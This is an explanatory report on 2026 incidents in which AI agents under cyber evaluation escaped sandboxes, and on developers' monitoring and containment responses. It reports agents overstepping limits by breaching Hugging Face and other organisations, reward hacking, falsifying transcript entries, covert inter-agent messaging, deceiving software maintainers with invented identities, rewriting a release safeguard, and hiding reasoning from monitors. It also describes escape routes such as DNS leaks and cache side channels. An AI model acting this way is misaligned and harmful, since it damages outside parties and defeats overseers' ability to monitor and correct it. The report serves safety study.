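OpenAI left the classifiers off to measure the most the models could do, since the results would otherwise have reflected the filtering. That reason applies less easily to auto-review, because a reviewer that stops an agent from leaving its sandbox does not lower the agent's score on a task it can complete inside.

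### What the agents did

Some of the agents escaped onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code and data.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later examined the agents' reasoning and messages. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages through the package service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

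Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow an attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They were reluctant to rely on it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get round this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

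OpenAI described the same conduct as an attempt to find the solutions online. The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues used software to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent. The software labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for a solution or for records of other runs. Either way, the agents were reward hacking, as o3 had done a year earlier, but this time they harmed an outside company. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

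The agents also influenced one another. Some assigned work to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. One agent's discovery drew in most of the 700 attackers, so their failures were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Contact between agents is also a form of access, and OpenAI had accidentally granted it by giving them all the same package service.

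Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not include how well its safeguards had worked. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends much more on that model's judgement.

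### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
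- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by the agents made the package service crash. Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it and took it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations after blocking the routes it knew about. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI reduced the agents' access after the crash to repair a fault in its software. It removed a shared credential and restricted the requests the agents could make. But the crash was also evidence about the models, which had looked for a way out and could be expected to look for another. OpenAI restarted the evaluations with the same research model and with tasks that were still impossible. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

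A developer that finds this kind of conduct in one test should consider it when deciding what access to grant in the next. Here, that would have meant keeping the research model out of ExploitGym until someone could explain what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity on its own systems.

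### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but it had focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents. It monitored research work such as training and evaluation less closely, so the agents instructed to attack software had less supervision than the coding agents.

OpenAI said that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it had learned what to look for. Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June, a tool raised an alert and staff investigated, but the run continued.

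Monitoring also depends on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the entries showed a different command from the one actually run. The examples they noticed were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers received. On 6 October, METR urged developers to treat their tools for observing models as critical to security.

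### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six test runs out of 141,006 in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, Claude did have access. It took the real systems it found for part of the exercise, at least to begin with. The three models involved then reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

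- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year 2026. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it had already broken in.

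Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair where Claude acted on a false belief Anthropic had given it, but it describes Opus 4.7's runs poorly. The research model's better conduct is encouraging, though Anthropic cautioned that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic later counted a fourth incident in the same partner's tests and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that outside partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The outlet had reported over the summer on breaches at three AI labs that shared one vendor, so one supplier's mistake can apparently expose several developers' models.

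AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which the agents had to solve challenges on simulated networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

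AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, compared with one of Sol's 35. These are not reliable rates for either model, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort in which later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. AISI's misconduct cases began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

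| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | None | None | Open |
| How the models got online | They escaped the sandbox | A configuration error left it open | AISI connected them |
| What exposed the problem | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, six days after the break-in ended | A search of old records, about three months after the earliest incident | A general security alert, on the fourth day |

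None of the three had a monitor watching the test closely enough to stop the first unauthorised action.

### Contained tests before live connections

These cases suggest that a developer should start with a contained test and give the model a live connection only if it behaved acceptably there. The developer should monitor both stages at least as strictly as the released product.

In the contained stage, the tester should record the agent's conduct as well as its score. If an agent spends hours probing its sandbox, that is a finding even if it fails the task. Someone also has to check every route out of the test machines before the first run. Anthropic said such a check could have exposed its problem sooner.

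The order alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI believed its test was contained. Monitoring therefore has to start with the first contained run, and the people who receive the alerts need the authority to end it. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That much extra computing is reasonable for a test that asks a model to attack computers.

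Testers can also give agents much less than full internet access. If agents need to download tools, testers can supply them in advance or allow access only to the sites that host them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber test, whereas access was previously the default.

Testers could remove one cause of concerning behaviour by checking that their tasks are possible. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, some of Anthropic's could not reach their intended targets, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt made an agent believe that it had to go beyond its task. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Ordinary work also involves missing files and withheld permissions, so testers should deliberately keep a few impossible tasks in the contained stage to see whether the model reports the problem or tries to break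 out.

Containment can make a test less realistic. AISI says its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. It could not say from these tests whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI plans to simulate networks with defences, which would make the test harder without connecting it to anyone else's computers. Google similarly tested browser agents on copies of websites.

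### Whether an artificial test produces artificial behaviour

A sceptic could say that the testers created the behaviour they found, so it does not show that the models are inclined to misbehave outside a test. The testers told the models to attack, gave some of them impossible tasks, and in Anthropic's case said that nothing was real.

The objection is persuasive about how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI said that it had observed a few events under very specific conditions and could not tell how likely they were in other settings. In a passage of its technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI also says it is uncertain to what extent Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people.

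But the objection is less helpful to a developer deciding on access. A model that will attack anything it takes to be simulated is safe with a live connection only if it can reliably tell what is real. Mythos 5 had good evidence that it was on the internet and dismissed it. It might make the same mistake with a customer's systems, and the damage would be just as great as if the attack were malicious.

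The artificial setting does not excuse the behaviour of Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's agents, because neither result depends on the model mistaking the target for a simulation. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. OpenAI's agents ignored instructions that limited how they could complete the task, and spent days trying to hide that they had done so.

### What a test without safeguards says about the product

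OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their released products would have behaved differently. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. After the incident, OpenAI designed a test to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also applied auto-review to some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

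A failure rate measured without safeguards is therefore a poor estimate of the product's failure rate. It can still matter, because even a large relative reduction can leave many failures. If a model misbehaved in one run out of ten without safeguards, and safeguards reduced that rate a hundredfold, it would still misbehave in one run out of a thousand. A service with 100,000 similar runs a day would then have about 100 incidents a day. These figures are hypothetical, and ordinary customers rarely set tasks like those in ExploitGym.

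The reduction also depends on how people use the model. A programmer who connects it to tools through the API writes a different system prompt and may not use auto-review at all. Cyberattack classifiers may not flag an agent that deletes a colleague's files during routine work. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for investigators include which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse under other circumstances. A developer needs the same information before it can apply a test result to a product.

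The test without safeguards is most useful for working out how much a product relies on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, had the same training as the commercial model. Its conduct is a reason not to offer similar tools without the safeguards missing from the test. The developer should then repeat the test with the proposed tools and the safeguards on, as Anthropic did when it measured attacks on its browser agent before and after adding safeguards.

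Results from tests without safeguards apply most directly to a developer's own research systems, where models often run without the product's safeguards. So OpenAI's first pauses after the incident affected its own training and testing, while its customers kept their tools.

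## How OpenAI withdrew and restored tool access, July to October 2026

OpenAI took tools away from models in its own research systems twice in 2026, first after the attack on Hugging Face in July and again after a model in training got onto the internet on 20 September. These are the most direct examples so far of a developer removing tools because of what its models did in training or testing. Each time, OpenAI also had to decide when to give the tools back.

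### The first withdrawal

OpenAI described its response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Then it reviewed computing jobs one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

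Restoring code execution first was sensible, because researchers can do little with a coding model that cannot run code, and a sound sandbox limits the damage the model could do.

OpenAI was stricter with the research model that had supplied about 95% of the agents. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, but gave no condition for restoring it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but customers kept using it with the product's safeguards. Retiring the research model was also much less disruptive because it had no customers.

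OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August, the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, and wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding."

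The July attack was only one reason for the longer pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." That may be true of the lasting rules, but the first pause on code and internet tools was clearly a reaction to the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", so the models' conduct probably contributed to the longer pause too.

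### The August requirements

The new rules were meant to prevent a single failure from letting agents escape. Jobs that run code written by a model now need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a break-in to one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, a sensible change given that hundreds of agents had used one to communicate and escape.

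OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, with an extra rule for Astra. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Because the monitoring threshold depends on capability, a weaker model with a worse record of misconduct could fall outside the requirement.

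OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff stop a run by default when they are unsure, whereas in June they had let a flagged run continue. The two periods together could still give an agent about an hour, so the sandbox has to contain it during that time.

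The monitoring overhead of roughly 20% applies only to monitored inference, the computing used to run a model, and it varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it, but The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be about 10% of its total inference.

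### The September withdrawal

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) summarises the report that OpenAI published five days after the September incident. The incident began when an internal research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to reach search engines directly failed.

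The model then found a gap in the environment's DNS service, which looks up the numerical addresses behind website names. OpenAI had misconfigured the service, so it forwarded lookups outside the environment. The model used this route to send questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

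If the system had classed this as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the run. They took about two and a half hours. As in June, OpenAI detected a problem but did not act on it quickly.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. It said it would not resume training the model involved. To close the gap, it added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

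OpenAI had good reason to stop the other models while it looked for similar gaps, even though the incident involved only a few questions to a chatbot. The harm was small partly because the task was harmless, and another model in the same environment might have used the gap for something worse. OpenAI had also spent August strengthening its research systems, so the incident was evidence that this work had missed something.

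### The return to training without the internet

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune. OpenAI explained the new arrangements on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before the July incident, it had turned off internet access only for some tasks. It now runs frontier training and most evaluations without live internet access.

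OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" from stored and indexed web content. The models still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and coding environments, but can communicate only with authorised agents. The research systems keep some connections to outside networks, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments.

The few connections that OpenAI kept after July for authentication, logging and metrics are a possible weakness. OpenAI later had teams of its own agents look for ways out in isolated copies of its infrastructure, and gave them the code and configuration details. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to OpenAI, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

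The agents also found ways to escape from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which they exchanged information between isolated environments through differences in the timing of a processor's cache. They did this without a network connection or a shared writable file.

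The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. The flaw affected software far beyond OpenAI and could let an attacker run code on vulnerable systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. A developer can therefore keep its software up to date and still have an exploitable sandbox.

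OpenAI was right to attack its own defences, and it patched the weaknesses it found. The tests are less convincing as evidence that the repaired systems are secure. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the agents found no easy way to get online without its monitoring detecting them. There may still be routes that take more effort or that the monitoring would detect. Detectable routes matter because the September run continued for hours, even though OpenAI's monitor noticed the breach within 15 minutes. OpenAI also relied on its own models to search for weaknesses, and a model could deliberately overlook some of them. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos Preview.

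*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI will keep the models offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not said what would meet that condition. It could, for example, require that a new red team with a fixed budget fail to escape unnoticed, and that staff stop every rehearsed breach within 30 minutes. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI was still training models without live internet access.

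A model trained offline can practise searching stored pages, but these may be a poor substitute for websites that change in response to what it does. It may first use the live internet only after training, when OpenAI has little evidence of how it behaves there. OpenAI should therefore treat that first connection as a new grant of access and begin with a few closely monitored tasks.

Complete physical separation from the internet would be stricter still. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require research teams to be at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would be worth it.

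### Evidence about the model and about its environment

OpenAI based its decisions on evidence about the model, such as an attempt to get round a restriction, and evidence about the environment, such as a misconfigured service that lets the attempt succeed. A misconfigured service would be a reason for repairs even if no model had tried to use it.

| Decision | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the environment |
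|---|---|---|
| Retire the July research model | It supplied most of the agents in the attack | Less important, since a repair would not change the model |
| Pause code and internet tools in July | Agents had escaped and attacked a company | A shared service had given them a way out |
| Hold the largest training run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | OpenAI was still testing its safeguards |
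| Stop training the September model for good | It had got round its internet restrictions | OpenAI closed the gap but still ended the training |
| Pause the most capable models in September | One model's conduct prompted the pause | DNS was misconfigured and the automatic stop failed |
| Resume training on 1 October | Not among the reported reasons for resuming | OpenAI had repaired weaknesses and improved its shutdown systems |

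The models' conduct mattered most when OpenAI decided what to do with the models involved. For other models, that conduct prompted the pauses, but when work resumed depended largely on repairs to the environment. This is partly because engineers can close a gap in the environment in a few days and test the fix, while nobody has an equally quick way to show that a model will stop looking for gaps.

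Repairs can reasonably decide whether offline training resumes, because a model that misbehaves inside a secure sandbox does little harm. But they are not enough to justify live access, where a model can affect other people without escaping a sandbox. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it cited the current state of alignment research, as well as monitoring and security, as a reason to keep training offline. It therefore imposed a lasting limit on tools partly because it could not be sure its models would behave well.

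OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number suggests that the two incidents behind the pauses were a small part of the unauthorised activity, although it does not measure how serious the activity was. OpenAI might have restricted its models' tools earlier if it had searched its records sooner.

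### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the August requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. The delayed work included safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, which was the right priority because it needed their results to decide what else could resume.

Waiting can also put a company behind its competitors. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but told Axios that how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

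Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. She argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than delay for a fixed time. OpenAI reviewed workloads individually, which is closer to her recommendation than the phrase "two-week pause" suggests. But this approach depends on sound judgement about whether the standard has been met, and OpenAI made that judgement itself both times. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

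### Stopping and approving runs after October

*Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI introduced in November. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job is still authorised before generating output. Once someone revokes the authorisation, output stops within 35 seconds, even if the job's own software does not follow the instruction to stop. OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if Control Room itself fails.

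This would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, and the September delay came partly from confusion about that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system.

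OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for research jobs that run models as agents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so researchers have to justify a model's access before the job starts. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, and its board's Safety and Security Committee take part in the process, so the judgement remains inside the company.

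Outsiders may soon have more evidence to challenge it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. Apollo will send a team of six for four months. It will examine the claims, among others, that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use.

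Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo's work concerns the models' conduct, which had played little part in the decision to resume training. Its findings could affect what access OpenAI grants next, but Apollo will report them months after the October restart.

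## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: one released with limits, one withheld

Between its two withdrawals of tools from its research systems, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September 2026, with limits on cybersecurity work. Later that month it withheld an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The two decisions are unusually easy to compare because the same company made them within four weeks. However, OpenAI published a long system card for the first model and only a brief explanation for withholding the second, so there is less evidence about the second decision.

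### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had reached that level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

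These results concern capability, but OpenAI planned for two ways that capability could lead to harm. A malicious user could direct the model to attack something, or the model could take unauthorised action by itself. So although safeguards were required because of a capability result, the model's conduct affected which ones it needed.

OpenAI applied the new controls to its own staff first. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitored all use of Astra models with tools. It also introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted access before staff could use an Astra model widely as a coding agent.

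A bad result on a conduct test could now keep a model from using OpenAI's own tools. Anthropic's response to Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 made no such link between test results and tool access. However, OpenAI's description of the controls does not give the score a model needs to pass.

### What ordinary users received

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access "in the coming days" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A few days is long enough to notice a common fault but too short to learn much about rare misconduct.

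OpenAI restricted what ordinary users could do with general tools, such as a browser or a coding environment, but *Path to Astra* names no such tool that the company withheld from them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the launch version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and more defenders were to get them later through Daybreak.

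OpenAI also extended its misconduct monitoring to every customer's use of Astra with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. The user may then review the action and let the work continue in ChatGPT or Codex, but a task run through the API ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the system might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

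This partly solves a problem that dates back to the ChatGPT plugins, because OpenAI can inspect the model's requests even when API customers connected the tools themselves. It still can't see everything a customer's software does with a request. In ChatGPT and Codex, the person making the final check is also a user who wants the task finished, as with OpenAI's long-horizon model.

### The conduct results that OpenAI reported

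OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The results in the table come from OpenAI's system card, except for the last row, which gives the UK AI Security Institute's result as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
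|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted service outside its ExploitGym task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in an office task, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed a simulated supply chain attack outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

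The first test is the most closely related to the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a service outside the task. Sol attacked the service in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to match this test. It had penalised cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that those penalties also discouraged cheating here.

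The office tasks are better evidence about ordinary tool use. OpenAI put the models in simulated email, messaging, sales and browsing applications, with ambiguous instructions and a safe way to finish every task. Adding instructions on when to ask the user reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% of the relevant cases, but did not reduce data leaks, which still occurred in 4.5%. A developer could reasonably conclude that Astra is safer than Sol and still require a person to approve every payment.

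OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live, then tried to release the code.

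Both examples resemble Mythos Preview's behaviour inside Anthropic, where the model also obtained credentials it was not supposed to have. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although its overall record was better. That increase is a reason for a developer deciding on tools to keep credentials out of the model's reach, whatever the total number of flags.

### Why the good results were uncertain

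Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI allowed, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, given the high evaluation awareness and the short testing time.

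In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote so little that a monitor that saw only the reasoning missed the misconduct. The monitor that OpenAI uses for customers also sees actions, and OpenAI thought that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning. Subtle ones, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, might not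 be.

OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests showed that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, a real improvement over the model customers were already using. But OpenAI relied on good conduct in tests that Astra often recognised as tests, and on a monitor that got less information from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that finding no failures in these tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

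### The UK institute's result

On 28 September, AISI published a post titled *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into software that other people build on. AISI designed the test after models had attacked real open-source projects, including in the incident during its own tests that summer.

The model received a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real systems. AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off.

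Astra completed a supply chain attack outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, an older model. According to Help Net Security, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block such behaviour.

OpenAI almost certainly had an earlier form of this result when it released the model. The system card, dated 3 September, includes AISI's findings, and its list of later changes does not mention adding them. However, the card reports 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not state whether the internet was in scope. This figure and the 29.2% figure may come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so OpenAI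 may not have seen the higher figure before release.

OpenAI reported the finding in the system card and stressed that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If the model attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. OpenAI also noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their scope. Help Net Security's report on the September post includes no response from OpenAI.

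OpenAI did not visibly reduce Astra's access in response to the post. On 29 September, the day after AISI published it, OpenAI updated the system card to cover "dots", its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. There is no public evidence that AISI's result affected the agents' design.

### Why two tests ranked the models differently

Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's ExploitGym test but much worse in AISI's test, even though both tests gave the model a hard cyber task and an improper shortcut. A developer that had seen only one of the results would have wrongly predicted the other.

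Capability may explain some of the difference. A model has to be willing and able to complete a supply chain attack, and Sol may have started attacks that it could not finish. Capability is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general.

The tests also differed in setting. OpenAI placed two services near the task, while AISI simulated an internet with software projects and people that Astra could deceive. Astra may have learned to leave the test's own systems alone without learning to do the same with other people's. This is an inference, but it is consistent with OpenAI's caution that its test covered only two services.

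AISI's findings also suggest safeguards that would work for models with tools. When AISI made the limits explicit, successful attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500, according to the system card. A few extra words made a large difference, although two successful attacks would still be serious if the targets were real. Customers often don't state the limits of a task, so the software around the model should supply them and block access to anything outside them.

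Astra also asked for permission in 81% of the runs, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission is a safeguard only if a person reads the request, so the software has to hold a risky action until someone answers.

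### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The next day, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributed the decision to safety and alignment concerns from internal testing.

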